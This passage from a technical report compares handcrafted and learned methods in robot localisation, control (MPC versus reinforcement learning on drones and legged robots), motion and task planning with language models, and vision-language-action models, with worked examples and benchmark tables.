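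Aria's SLAM, Meta's own program, was far more accurate than the others. It had the advantage of processing each trip after it ended, so it could use later pictures to correct earlier positions. It also kept re-estimating the properties of the cameras and the frame, which shift as the glasses warm up or bend. When Krishnan and colleagues held these properties at their factory values in their own optimisation, accuracy fell sharply. Four of the nine researchers worked for Meta, but the survey points provide a check independent of Meta's software.

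Other systems have improved since. *AnchorFlow-VIO* (Yadav, 2026) lists scores from the public leaderboard on 19 October 2026, when the best system with one camera and an IMU had reached 57.1 on short trips. Yadav's own system scored 47.2, about twice the 23.0 for the organisers' run of ORB-SLAM3 on the same leaderboard. Yadav's system tracks image patches with a handcrafted method and builds on Basalt, an existing classical tracker, so handcrafted methods still had room to improve.

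Yadav's tests also show that such a system can be fragile. On one test trip, the estimated position jumped by 181 metres between consecutive pictures. Searching for points more densely raised the score on one recording from 17.8 to 49.0 but lowered it on another from 79.0 to 72.6. Cioffi and Scaramuzza list the need for such manual tuning among the main drawbacks of handcrafted front ends, and they expect networks to reduce it if the training data resemble the conditions of use.

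### What devices use

Most of the available designs are classical, but they come from research devices and prototypes, so they are limited evidence about consumer phones, headsets and drones. For the Aria glasses, *HumanEgo* (2026) describes a cloud service that combines camera and IMU data, then applies loop closure and global optimisation. However, the service is closed-source, and its front end may well include neural networks.

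*RoboCap* (2026) describes a headset that records people's movements as training data for robots. Its developers built the tracker from established components, including patch tracking, an estimator that optimises only the most recent part of the path, and recognition of places by their appearance. After the recording, bundle adjustment refines the keyframes. *RoboCap-10k* (2026), a later paper on data from the headset, reports an average LaMAria score of 72.4 for RoboCap's SLAM system, compared with 75.9 for Aria's. In a motion-capture studio, the median error was 3 millimetres. The developers ran these tests themselves, but the LaMAria server scores every entry against hidden survey points.

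Hardware can also make matching easier. The smart glasses described in *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (2025) take more than 100 pictures a second, so points move very little between pictures, and the developers could use Lucas-Kanade as their main tracking method. The path computed for the glasses differed from the one computed by Aria's tracker by 0.58 metres, or 0.39 metres after bundle adjustment. A faster camera removes some of the large image movements that gave learned matching its advantage on the campus drone, but it also leaves less time to process each picture.

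## Controlling robots that walk and fly

Once a drone or walking robot has estimated its position, a controller computes the next motor commands, often hundreds of times a second. For years, many of the most capable machines used model predictive control (MPC), which uses equations of the robot's motion to plan its next few moves. Engineers increasingly replace or supplement MPC with reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a policy, a function from observations to actions, by trial and reward.

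By 2026, learned policies had beaten MPC at drone racing and controlled the whole bodies of some humanoid robots. But they learned in simulators that people had built from the same physics, so much of the older expertise remained in use.

### Feedback control

A feedback controller measures the current state, compares it with the desired one and acts to reduce the difference. The motor in a robot's knee might follow this rule:

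torque = a · (target angle − measured angle) − b · (speed of the joint)

The first term turns the joint towards its target, and the second slows it down so that it doesn't swing past the target. The numbers a and b set the strength of each term. The rule takes only a few operations, so a small chip can apply it thousands of times a second. But it uses measurements from only one joint and corrects only errors that have already appeared. To lift a foot without falling, a robot has to shift its weight beforehand, and another part of the program has to calculate when and how far.

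### How model predictive control looks ahead

An MPC controller repeatedly solves a small optimisation problem. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, write it roughly like this:

minimise c(x_N) + Σₖ c(xₖ, uₖ), for k from 0 to N − 1

subject to xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt · f(xₖ, uₖ) and h(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ 0

The state x contains quantities such as position and speed, and x₀ is the measured state. The command u goes to the motors, and the model f predicts how the state changes over a short time Δt. The cost c penalises whatever the designer wants to avoid, such as distance from a target, and h expresses limits such as maximum thrust. The solution is a plan for N steps, but the controller carries out only the first, then measures the new state and solves the problem again.

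Suppose a cart's position x changes by exactly u at each step, and the controller should bring it to zero without violent moves. Planning two steps ahead, it minimises

x₀² + u₀² + x₁² + u₁² + x₂²

Working backwards is easiest. The last move affects only u₁² + (x₁ + u₁)², which is smallest at u₁ = −x₁/2, where it equals x₁²/2. The first move must therefore minimise u₀² + 1.5(x₀ + u₀)², which gives u₀ = −0.6x₀.

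From x = 10, the plan is to move by −6 to 4 and then by −2 to 2. After the first move, however, the controller plans two new steps from 4, so it moves by −2.4 to 1.6. If someone pushes the cart from 4 to 7 after the first move, the controller plans from 7 instead:

| Position | Start | After move 1 | After move 2 | After move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC, no push | 10 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| MPC with the push | 10 | 4, pushed to 7 | 2.8 | 1.12 |
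| Original plan with the push | 10 | 4, pushed to 7 | 5 | – |

Here the optimisation always gives the same rule, u = −0.6x, so a designer could program that rule directly. The optimisation becomes worthwhile when there are limits to respect. If the motor can move the cart by at most 3 per step, the controller takes it from 10 to 7, then 4, then 1.6. For a heavy machine that cannot stop at once, planning within the limits also means braking well before an obstacle.

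Solving the problem again at every step also corrects for some errors in the model. If the motor delivers only 80% of each command, the cart still goes from 10 to 5.2 and then 2.7. But if it delivers four times the command, the cart goes from 10 to −14 and then to 19.6, ending up farther from 0 after each correction.

### Training a policy in simulation

Model predictive control (MPC) optimises while the robot moves, whereas reinforcement learning (RL) does most of its computation during training. The trained policy only has to run a network once for each command.

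To train a walking policy, engineers build a simulator of the robot and choose a reward, perhaps with points for keeping to the requested speed and a penalty for falling. The network's first commands are nearly random, and the simulated robot soon falls over. After many attempts, training adjusts the network so that the commands used in the more successful ones become more likely. For a policy π, the direction of improvement is the average over attempts of

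R · Σₜ ∇ log π(uₜ | xₜ)

where R is the total reward of an attempt and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. The equations of motion do not appear in this formula. The program only has to run the simulator and record what happens, so it can learn from abrupt events such as a foot hitting the ground, which cause trouble for optimisers that need smooth functions.

No simulator matches a real robot exactly, so a policy may come to depend on a detail the simulator gets wrong, such as the friction of the floor. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies such details during training. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the company Figure did this for its Figure 02 humanoid. The company trained one network to control thousands of simulated robots in parallel, each with different physical properties, on varied terrain and with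 trips, slips and shoves. According to the company, the network gathered years of simulated experience in a few hours and then worked on the real robot without further tuning.

The cart example shows why randomisation helps. Suppose the policy is u = −ax, and training chooses a to minimise the squared distance from zero after one move. If the simulated motor always delivers exactly the commanded move, training chooses a = 1, which takes the cart from 10 to 0. But if the real motor is twice as strong, the cart jumps to −10, then back to 10, and never settles.

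Now suppose training uses motors of half, normal and double strength equally often. The best average result comes from a = 2/3. From 10, the cart goes to 6.7, 3.3 or −3.3, depending on the motor, and it keeps getting closer to zero with all three. The policy is more robust, but it no longer reaches zero in one move with the normal motor. This is worthwhile if the real motor's strength is within or near the range used in training.

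### Why reinforcement learning won at drone racing

Song and colleagues, at the University of Zurich and Intel, tested an RL policy against two controllers based on MPC, using a drone that had to fly through seven gates in order as fast as possible. The first controller, trajectory tracking, calculates the fastest possible flight in advance, which takes hours, and then uses MPC to keep the drone on that schedule. The second, contouring control, uses MPC to advance along a path as fast as it can without a fixed schedule.

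All three methods started from the same simple model of the drone. The researchers then tested them on that model, on a simulator with more realistic aerodynamics, and on a real drone. In simulation, they used 50 random starting positions and added a delay of 40 milliseconds. The table gives the average lap time and the success rate:

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
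| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

On the simple model, both MPC controllers were faster than RL when they finished, but they failed much more often as conditions diverged from the model. Engineers had previously had to fly more slowly to make both work on real drones. Trajectory tracking had a 100% success rate and a lap time of 6.12 seconds, achieved by planning with less thrust than the drone could produce. Contouring control averaged 5.8 seconds after an expert tuned it at the track.

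Better optimisation could not explain RL's win over MPC. Song and colleagues trained an RL policy to follow the same schedule as the MPC controller, with the same objective. The policy followed the schedule less closely than MPC did, and both performed poorly in the realistic simulator.

The researchers then kept the RL algorithm and changed the objective. Their racing policy had no schedule or path to follow. At each step, its reward was

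(previous distance to the next gate) − (current distance) − 0.01 · (rotation speed)

with a penalty of 10 for a crash and a bonus of 10 for finishing. Even without domain randomisation, a policy trained on this reward passed every gate in the realistic simulator, while a policy trained to follow the schedule failed there.

The schedule fails because the fastest possible flight uses all the available thrust. A drone that falls behind, perhaps because its battery voltage has dropped, has no spare thrust to catch up. If it still tries to reach its scheduled position, it may cut a corner and hit a gate. A policy trained with the progress reward can arrive late and aim for the middle of the gate.

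Song and colleagues conclude that RL won because it optimised a better objective. The experiment supports this, but the choice of objective depended partly on the method. They note that classical optimal control cannot handle the progress reward, which is not convex, so using the better objective required RL. A future MPC method that could handle a similar objective might close some of the gap. The study also compared RL with only two MPC designs, on a single track.

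After ten minutes of training on an ordinary workstation, the policy also beat three professional pilots, including the 2019 Drone Racing League champion. It had the advantage of reacting faster than the pilots, and 36 motion-capture cameras gave it almost perfect measurements of the drone's position. *Race to Recovery* (2026), a paper on safety systems for cars, reports that a separate RL system, Swift, beat champion pilots while relying only on sensors on the drone. The paper also reviews work on racing and drifting, and calls RL the strongest demonstrated approach to control at the limits of a vehicle's grip, ahead of the best MPC.

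### What each controller did better on a walking robot

The comparison is less one-sided for ordinary walking. Akki and Chen (2025), in *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning Based Control*, simulated the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that weighs 12 kilograms. Both controllers had to walk straight ahead at 0.5 metres per second. The researchers then pushed the robot harder and harder until its body touched the ground. These are the approximate limits:

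| Direction of push | RL | MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 520 N | 260 N |
| Backwards | 950 N | 330 N |
| To one side | 210 N | 290 N |
| To the other side | 250 N | 340 N |

RL withstood much stronger pushes along the direction of travel, while MPC withstood stronger ones from the side. Akki and Chen attribute this partly to how each controller used the legs. The RL policy relied heavily on the knees, which drive the robot forwards, while MPC spread the effort over all three joints of each leg. After a moderate push of 150 newtons, RL returned to a steady walk about 0.25 seconds sooner than MPC when pushed from behind and 0.33 seconds sooner when pushed from the side, but took 0.3 seconds longer when pushed from the front.

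RL also used less energy. Its cost of transport, the energy used divided by weight times distance, was 1.768, compared with 2.993 for MPC. For this robot, that is about 210 joules per metre instead of 350. But when the robot's body did hit the ground, the RL policy had difficulty getting it walking again, while MPC could recover.

On slippery or uneven ground, the policy walked more slowly and less steadily. This is weak evidence against RL in general, because the policy had trained only on flat ground with normal friction, and domain randomisation would have trained it on varied terrain. Akki and Chen also report no results for MPC on those surfaces.

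The MPC side of the comparison was also unusual. The controller used predictive sampling, which tries several random variations of a plan in the simulator and keeps the best. It therefore planned with MuJoCo, the same physics engine used for the test. MPC never has such an accurate model of a real robot, and the drone experiment shows how much the difference can matter.

### How Spot came to use both

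Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, inspects factories and other industrial sites. The company's *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a rare description of a controller in commercial use. The original version ran dozens of model predictive controllers at once, each with a different pattern of steps. A hand-designed function scored their plans, and the robot used the best one. This took less than a millisecond.

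Spot walked for hundreds of hours between falls on average, so the handcrafted method was already good. But running its many controllers took computing power and energy. Changing the scoring function to prevent one kind of fall could cause falls in other situations. Engineers had to devise a strategy for every awkward situation, such as stepping over the edge of a container onto a greasy floor.

Boston Dynamics therefore trained a policy for the part of the strategy that was hardest to program and kept its model-based controller for the rest. Spot no longer needed to run many MPC controllers in parallel. Boston Dynamics trained the policy in more than a million simulations with random stairs, friction and roughness, and rewarded it for following commands without falling or bumping into things.

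Boston Dynamics tested the policy on robots that walked a total of more than 2,000 hours a week. When a robot fell and engineers could reproduce the fall in simulation, they added it to the training or test scenarios. The company reports that Spot became less likely to fall, especially on slick or irregular surfaces, but gives no new figure for the time between falls.

The company acknowledges that the assumptions in the MPC model still largely constrain the whole combined system, including the policy. One assumption is that the legs step in a regular rhythm. In an experiment with a model-based controller that did not require this rhythm, a robot using a learned policy climbed boxes more than 70 centimetres high.

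### What Atlas uses in 2026

Boston Dynamics' *Large Behavior Models Atlas Find New Footing*, from August 2025, describes a network with 450 million parameters that directed Atlas, the company's humanoid robot, using camera images and a written instruction. Thirty times a second, the network set targets for the robot's hands, feet and torso. It sent these through the same interface that a human operator used with a virtual-reality headset, and that interface relied on MPC to move the limbs to their targets while keeping the robot balanced.

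In January 2026, the company unveiled a product version of Atlas. In *Training a Humanoid Robot for Hard Work*, Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi describe how they then used RL to train the robot to squat, lift a small fridge and carry it. They began with a simple animation of the movement and rewarded the policy for staying close to it and keeping hold of the fridge. The simulated robot practised for millions of hours while the program varied the weight of the fridge, the friction of the floor and the strength of the motors. The policy inferred much of this from sensors in the robot's own joints and adjusted its movements.

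Training used loads of 50 to 70 pounds (23 to 32 kilograms), but the real robot moved a fridge weighing more than 100 pounds (45 kilograms), with loose objects shifting inside. The policy therefore worked outside its training range, at least for weight. Rodriguez and colleagues call the result very consistent but give no success rate.

Outside accounts disagree about what else runs on the robot. *The Inner Loop, Solve or Predict*, a 2026 commentary by atomsfrontier, states that Atlas uses MPC for balance and reaching, with a learned policy on top to choose what to do. That description fits the August 2025 system better than the fridge policy, which controlled the whole body. In November 2026, engineers attached scooter wheels to Atlas's ankles, and the robot made a spinning jump. Slashdot's *Boston Dynamics Adds Wheels to Atlas Humanoid* (2026) quotes a description of this experiment as combining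 "classical model-based motor control with whole-body reinforcement learning". Here, "motor control" may refer only to the control of individual motors.

Boston Dynamics' own account is better evidence than the commentary. It shows a learned policy controlling the whole body in at least some tasks, but it doesn't establish that the company has removed MPC from everything Atlas does. The wheeled version is also only a research platform, which the company does not plan to sell, according to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026).

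### Figure and the 109,504 lines of code

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, from January 2026, states that a neural network called System 0 replaces 109,504 lines of hand-engineered C++ code. System 0 is the lowest of three layers that control the company's latest humanoid. The top layer interprets the scene and the spoken or written task, and the middle layer sets targets for every joint 200 times a second. System 0 turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second while keeping the robot balanced.

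Figure trained a small network, with 10 million parameters, to imitate more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, using reinforcement learning in more than 200,000 parallel simulations with domain randomisation. In a four-minute demonstration, its robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher, closing a drawer with its hip when its hands were full.

The number of lines measures how much code Figure no longer needs, not how well that code worked. Figure does not compare falls or failed tasks before and after the change. It had also introduced a learned walking controller ten months earlier, so some of the replaced code may already have been out of use. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company published neither error rates nor the number of attempts behind the video. The claim is good evidence that one developer has abandoned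 hand-written balance control, but weak evidence that the replacement is more reliable.

### Which control expertise stayed useful

Knowledge of dynamics has kept most of its value. The simulator in Akki and Chen's test solved this equation for both controllers:

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + G(q) = τ + Jᵀf

The vector q lists the robot's joint angles, and a dot marks a rate of change. M describes how the robot's mass is distributed, C how its moving parts affect one another, and G the pull of gravity. The other side of the equation has the motor torques τ and outside forces f, such as the ground pushing on a foot, which Jᵀ converts into torques. An MPC controller needs a model of this kind on the robot, while RL needs it during training, when a detailed simulation can take as long as necessary.

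The model still has to be accurate. Song and colleagues carefully measured their drone's properties, including its delay, and randomised only what they could not measure well. In February 2025, Boston Dynamics still called the transfer from simulation to hardware one of the most challenging parts of RL in robotics. It then built the new Atlas with only two types of body motor, partly because they were easier to simulate. The Russian article *Boston Dynamics поставила робота Atlas на колёса* (2026) describes how engineers tested the real motors and corrected the simulated ones before the wheeled experiment. A team that no longer writes controllers therefore still benefits from an engineer who understands why a motor weakens under load.

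Simplified models have lost more of their value. Contouring control, for example, followed a path planned with a model that treated the drone as a single point. Such simplifications made planning fast enough, but a trained policy needs them less.

Simple feedback loops mostly still run beneath the neural networks. The racing policy chose only the total thrust and the rotation speeds, and a conventional controller adjusted the motors at a higher frequency. Song and colleagues found that this division made it easier to transfer the policy to the real drone. Figure's 2025 walking policy also relied on fast torque feedback on the robot. But System 0 now sends commands to individual joints 1,000 times a second, so learning has moved into lower-level control.

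The case for keeping explicit safety limits rests more on reasoning than on measurements. An MPC controller can treat a joint's maximum angle as a constraint when it plans. A learned policy normally learns the limit through penalties, which make violations unlikely but do not rule them out. atomsfrontier argues that neural policies fail outside their training conditions in ways that are hard to predict and harder to certify. However, MPC respects its limits only as far as its model is correct, and both MPC drones crashed in the real world. A separate check that blocks dangerous commands would be useful with either method, and designing one requires knowing what the machine can withstand.

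Hand-written strategies have lost the most ground to learning. These include the drone's optimal schedule, the expert's tuning at the track, Spot's scoring function and, if the company's account is right, Figure's C++ code for balance. Some of this skill moved into designing rewards. Someone had to realise that a racing drone should earn points for progress towards the next gate, because lap time alone would have given it too little feedback to learn from. Even this work may shrink, since Figure did not write separate rewards for walking, turning, crouching and reaching. System 0 learned all of them by copying human movement.

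## Planning robot motions and tasks

A robot arm loading a dishwasher must avoid hitting the door and must open it before reaching inside. Motion planning finds a path that avoids collisions, and task planning finds a workable order of actions. Researchers wrote search programs for both long before deep learning became dominant in other fields.

By late 2026, the best language model had outperformed leading task planners on one demanding benchmark, though it was far more expensive to run. Neural networks also controlled robot arms directly in jobs that are very hard to program, such as folding laundry, but many of them failed when a scene differed slightly from their training data.

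### Growing a tree of safe postures

A motion planner treats each posture of the robot as a point. For an arm with two joints, the coordinates are the two joint angles, so the possible postures form a two-dimensional space. An arm with seven joints needs seven dimensions. A table becomes a forbidden region containing every posture in which the arm would touch it. Working out the whole region takes a lot of computation, but checking a single posture for collisions is easy.

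Sampling-based planners rely on that check. One of the best known is the rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), which Steven LaValle introduced in 1998. It starts with a tree that contains only the current posture and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random posture.
2. Find the nearest posture already in the tree.
3. Take a short step from there towards the random posture.
4. If the step causes no collision, add its end point to the tree.

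When the tree reaches the goal, the planner traces the path back to the start.

Suppose both joints start at 0°, each step covers 10°, and the first random posture is (60°, 80°). That posture is 100° away, so the planner goes a tenth of the way and adds (6°, 8°) to its tree. If the next random posture is (46°, 8°), the planner tries a step from (6°, 8°) to (16°, 8°). If the arm would hit the table on the way, the planner discards that step and picks another random posture. Random postures fall most often in large unexplored areas, so the tree tends to grow into them.

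RRT is probabilistically complete, meaning that if there is a path with some clearance on all sides, the chance of finding one approaches 100% as the number of samples grows. But the guarantee sets no time limit. Suppose the tree can pass a narrow gap only if a sample lands in a region that fills 1% of the space. The chance that n samples all miss that region is 0.99ⁿ, or 37% for 100 samples and under 1% for 500. If the region fills only 0.01% of the space, the chance is still 95% for 500 samples. If no path exists, RRT keeps sampling without ever establishing that there is none.

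A handcrafted motion planner needs no training examples for a new room, but it does need an accurate model of the robot and everything the robot might hit. Such a model is hard to supply for a pile of laundry.

### Planning with preconditions and effects

Task planners work with facts and actions instead of joint angles. Users usually describe a task in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which lists what must be true before each action and what the action changes. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, give the example of a truck that delivers a package from Paris to London:

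| Action | Precondition | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Truck and package are in the same city | Package is in the truck and no longer in the city |
| Drive | A road connects the truck's city to the destination | Truck is at the destination and no longer in the old city |
| Unload | Package is in the truck | Package is in the truck's city and no longer in the truck |

If a truck and a package are both in Paris and the package must go to London, the truck can either load the package or drive to London empty. The planner uses a heuristic, a quick estimate of the remaining work, to decide which resulting state to explore first. A widely used heuristic called FF solves an easier version of the task in which facts never stop being true. After the truck loads the package, FF counts two remaining actions: drive and unload. After the truck drives off empty, FF counts three: drive back, load and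 unload. The real number is four, because the truck must also return to London, but the estimate still correctly favours loading.

A heuristic changes only the order in which the planner explores states. The planner applies an action only when its preconditions hold, so any plan it finds is valid for the model, even with a poor heuristic. If the number of states is finite, an exhaustive search can also prove that no plan exists, given enough time and memory.

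In Sutton's terms, the search is a general method that benefits from computation, while the heuristic contains human knowledge. Gestrin and Seipp (2026) write in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* that FF and other foundational heuristics each took years of theoretical work and hand-tuning.

### Language models as planners

Early language models planned badly. PlanBench, a benchmark from 2022, includes 600 puzzles about rearranging three to five blocks. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that, as of September 2024, the best conventional language model solved 62.6% of them. None reached 5% when the same puzzles were disguised by renaming the actions and relations.

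OpenAI's o1-preview, which generated a long chain of reasoning before answering, solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved 23.6% of 110 larger puzzles, which had 6 to 20 blocks. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 small puzzles in both versions, in about a quarter of a second each.

Corrêa and colleagues' results, which extend to models from 2026, changed this picture. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks, and checked every plan with a separate program. Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, was the strongest single classical planner. The last column of the table takes the best of three classical planners for each domain:

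| Tasks solved, out of 45 per domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini with random names | Scorpion Maidu | Best classical planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childsnack | 44 | 40 | 23 | 31 |
| Spanner | 45 | 44 | 30 | 38 |
| Blocksworld | 34 | 31 | 29 | 29 |
| Floortile | 25 | 18 | 21 | 21 |
| Transport | 30 | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Miconic | 36 | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| Sokoban | 15 | 14 | 22 | 22 |
| Rovers | 16 | 15 | 31 | 34 |
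| Total | 245 | 231 | 234 | 253 |

Gemini solved more tasks overall than any individual classical planner, mainly because it did well in domains with repetitive patterns of action. Choosing the best classical planner for each domain in advance would have solved slightly more tasks than Gemini did. Including Gemini among the choices would have raised the total to 282 tasks, so Gemini and the classical planners are strong in different domains.

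Gemini's reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains despite the random names, so familiarity may have helped with those. But it lost only seven tasks in total across the four domains it did not recognise.

The classical planners each used one processor core and 8 gigabytes of memory, with a 30-minute time limit, and usually finished within seconds, while the language models needed clusters of GPUs. The benchmark accepted any valid plan, but Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when a user needs the shortest one.

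*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four language models on 50 tasks written in plain English and checked every action against a hidden PDDL model. The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it had to write a complete plan in advance. When models acted one step at a time, and any impossible action ended the attempt, the best result was 40%. Models could look at the current state before acting, but they mostly did not. They also recognised fewer than 10% of the unsolvable tasks.

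The models in this study included the older and smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the success rates are weak evidence of how the strongest systems of late 2026 perform. Failure to recognise impossible tasks is a more persistent weakness, since o1-preview had identified only 27% of unsolvable block puzzles in 2024. A separate checker can reject an invalid plan, but it cannot establish that no valid plan exists.

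### Language models that write heuristics and planning models

A language model can also write the heuristic for a classical planner. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp asked DeepSeek R1 for 25 Python heuristics per domain and kept the one that did best on training tasks. For Blocksworld, the chosen heuristic adds one for each misplaced block and two for every block on top of it.

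With heuristics written by DeepSeek, a simple Python planner solved 373 of 720 test tasks. The best traditional heuristic solved 324, even though it ran in Fast Downward, a much faster planner. The difference is partly due to specialisation, because DeepSeek wrote a new heuristic for each domain, while the traditional ones have to work in all of them.

Gestrin and Seipp removed that advantage by asking for heuristics that work in any domain. Three language models repeatedly rewrote C++ programs, and the system kept those that solved more training tasks or solved them faster. Each run cost about $16 to $33. The best resulting heuristic solved 368 of 720 tasks in domains absent from training, compared with 352 for the best of 19 handcrafted heuristics. Gestrin and Seipp chose it from many candidates based on its test results, so luck may account for part of the 16-task lead.

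Its design was mostly a variant of FF, which the language models had evidently memorised. Planning expertise was therefore still useful, although researchers no longer had to supply it by hand. Because the surrounding search kept its guarantees, the hybrid avoids the invalid plans that language models produce on their own.

Language models can also translate a request into PDDL for a planner to solve. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that feedback from a planner substantially improved such translations across 13 domains. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) reports that nearly all translations of classical problems by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 worked in a planner, but their fidelity to the reference problems varied more. If a translation omits a truck's weight limit, for example, the planner can return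 a plan that is valid for the PDDL model but overloads the real truck.

### From camera images to arm movements

Vision-language-action (VLA) models predict robot movements from camera images, an instruction and usually the robot's joint positions. They don't need a list of facts or a map of obstacles. Developers start with a network trained on images and text from the web, then train it further to output movements. Most recent models for handling objects predict a short sequence of movements at a time.

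Several vision-language-action models succeed about 97% to 99% of the time on LIBERO, a set of simulated arm tasks (Kadam and Parsa, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models*). But in a modified version of LIBERO, two models that had scored above 90% fell to 0% when objects were moved slightly from their training positions. A newer model, π0.5, still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks. In another modified version, a different camera angle or starting posture cut success from about 95% to under 30%. A motion planner would search again from the new positions, provided a vision system measured them correctly.

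Tests on real robots provide better evidence, but they are small. *LM-X* (2026) compares three vision-language-action models after the same extra training on each task. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) compares VLAct, which had additional robot pretraining, with a similar model that did not. *World Action Planner* (2026) instead uses a learned model to predict the results of possible actions before the robot moves.

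| System and test | Trials per task | Success | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-X, seven tasks on four robots | 20 | 73.5% | GR00T N1.7 50.7%, π0.5 36.4% |
| VLAct, short familiar tasks | 10 | 92.5% | 77.5% without the pretraining |
| VLAct, long tasks outside training conditions | 10 | 82.5%, with partial credit | 47.5% without the pretraining |
| World Action Planner, two tasks | 20 | 70% and 60% | 10% on each for a planner without a world model |

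If a robot succeeds in 15 of 20 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 90%. The developers also tested their own systems. Results varied a lot between tasks. GR00T N1.7 beat LM-X 75% to 65% on one task and lost 20% to 80% on another. The VLAct results suggest that pretraining helps most in unfamiliar conditions, but none of these success rates would be high enough for unattended factory work.

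### Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, attributes the slow progress of general-purpose robots to a lack of data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest reported set of robot demonstrations lasted about one year. At that rate, he argues, collecting an equally large robot dataset would take 100,000 years.

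Goldberg proposes combining learning with conventional engineering, including motion planning, geometry and feedback control, to make robots useful enough to deploy now. The robots then collect data while doing paid work, and the data are used to improve the next version. His example is Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded. Its machines sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years of data in four years. Those data cover a narrow range of work, and Goldberg has a commercial interest in the argument.

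He also accepts Sutton's thesis that general learning methods will eventually win. Like Nielsen, he disputes the timing, and he claims only that engineering is the safest bet for the next few years.

The 100,000-year figure assumes that the rate of data collection never rises. Kadam and Parsa report about 10,000 hours of robot data for the model π0 and about 20,000 for the later LingBot-VLA, which improved steadily as its training data grew. Twenty thousand hours is about 2.3 years, so Goldberg's target is about 44,000 times larger. If the largest dataset doubled every year, it would reach the target in about 15 years.

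Robots may also need less data than language models did, because VLA models begin with knowledge from the web, but the evidence is mixed. In tests of π0.5, web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot data and had no statistically significant effect on overall success. Data from other robots and places mattered more in unfamiliar homes.

### Simulation, human video and robots' own experience

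Simulation can produce almost unlimited data, and it worked well for teaching robots to walk and fly. Goldberg argues that it is unreliable for manipulation, because an error of less than a millimetre in a simulated contact can decide whether a robot holds a glass or drops it. Developers still use simulated data for manipulation. Alibaba's Qwen-VLA, for example, trained on 7.2 million simulated movement sequences, among other data, and scored 97.9% on the LIBERO benchmark. But LIBERO is also a simulation, so the score is weak evidence against Goldberg's objection.

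Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but he considers precise 3D hand movements too hard to extract from it. Some newer systems avoid that step by learning a compact code for the change between video frames, then using a smaller amount of robot data to learn which movements correspond to each code. WholeBodyVLA learned such codes from first-person human video and succeeded in 78.0% of attempts on a humanoid robot, compared with 64.0% for a system built from separate modules. This is promising, but the two systems differed in more than their use of video.

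Robots can also learn from their own work without first relying on a conventionally engineered system. π*0.6, a VLA model, learned from demonstrations, its own attempts and corrections by experts. For each action, it was given an estimate of how much better or worse than expected the action had turned out. On its hardest tasks, including folding laundry and making espresso, this training more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The result supports Goldberg's plan to collect data from working robots but weakens his case that conventional engineering must come first.

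### Teaching Atlas through a classical controller

Teleoperation, in which people control a robot remotely, is slow, but good control software can make the resulting demonstrations more useful. Boston Dynamics and the Toyota Research Institute trained the August 2025 Atlas network on demonstrations that operators gave through a virtual-reality interface based on model predictive control (MPC), according to The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics and TRI use large behavior models to train Atlas humanoid* (2025). The controller kept the robot's limbs from hitting each other. The robot could not take steps with the first version of the interface. Trackers on the operators' feet later let them demonstrate tasks that combined walking and handling objects.

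The trained network predicts 1.6 seconds of movement at a time. The robot usually carries out the first half, and then the network predicts again from new images. MPC replans in a similar way, but this network learned its movements from demonstrations. Early versions could not recover when a part fell on the floor or a bin lid closed, so the team recorded demonstrations of recoveries and retrained the network without changing the algorithm.

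Toyota Research Institute (2025) states that developers can now add abilities that once required laborious programming "without writing a single new line of code". Neither organisation's account gives success rates, so the claim is about programming effort more than reliability. Expertise in scripting individual tasks has become less valuable here, but developers can now also use their expertise in MPC to produce training data. Boston Dynamics also planned to explore first-person recordings of people, so that some of the training data would not depend on its controller.

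## Solving logical constraints with SAT solvers

Language models recognised few of the unsolvable planning tasks. A SAT solver, by contrast, can prove that a problem has no solution, and engineers use such proofs to show that a chip or program has no errors of a given kind. Neural networks have not replaced the search algorithms in the leading solvers, but since 2025 language models have been rewriting the solvers' code, sometimes outperforming the best human work.

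### Turning a circuit into a formula

A SAT solver usually receives a formula as a list of clauses. Each clause lists conditions, at least one of which must hold. For example, (¬p ∨ q) requires p to be false or q to be true. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes every clause true.

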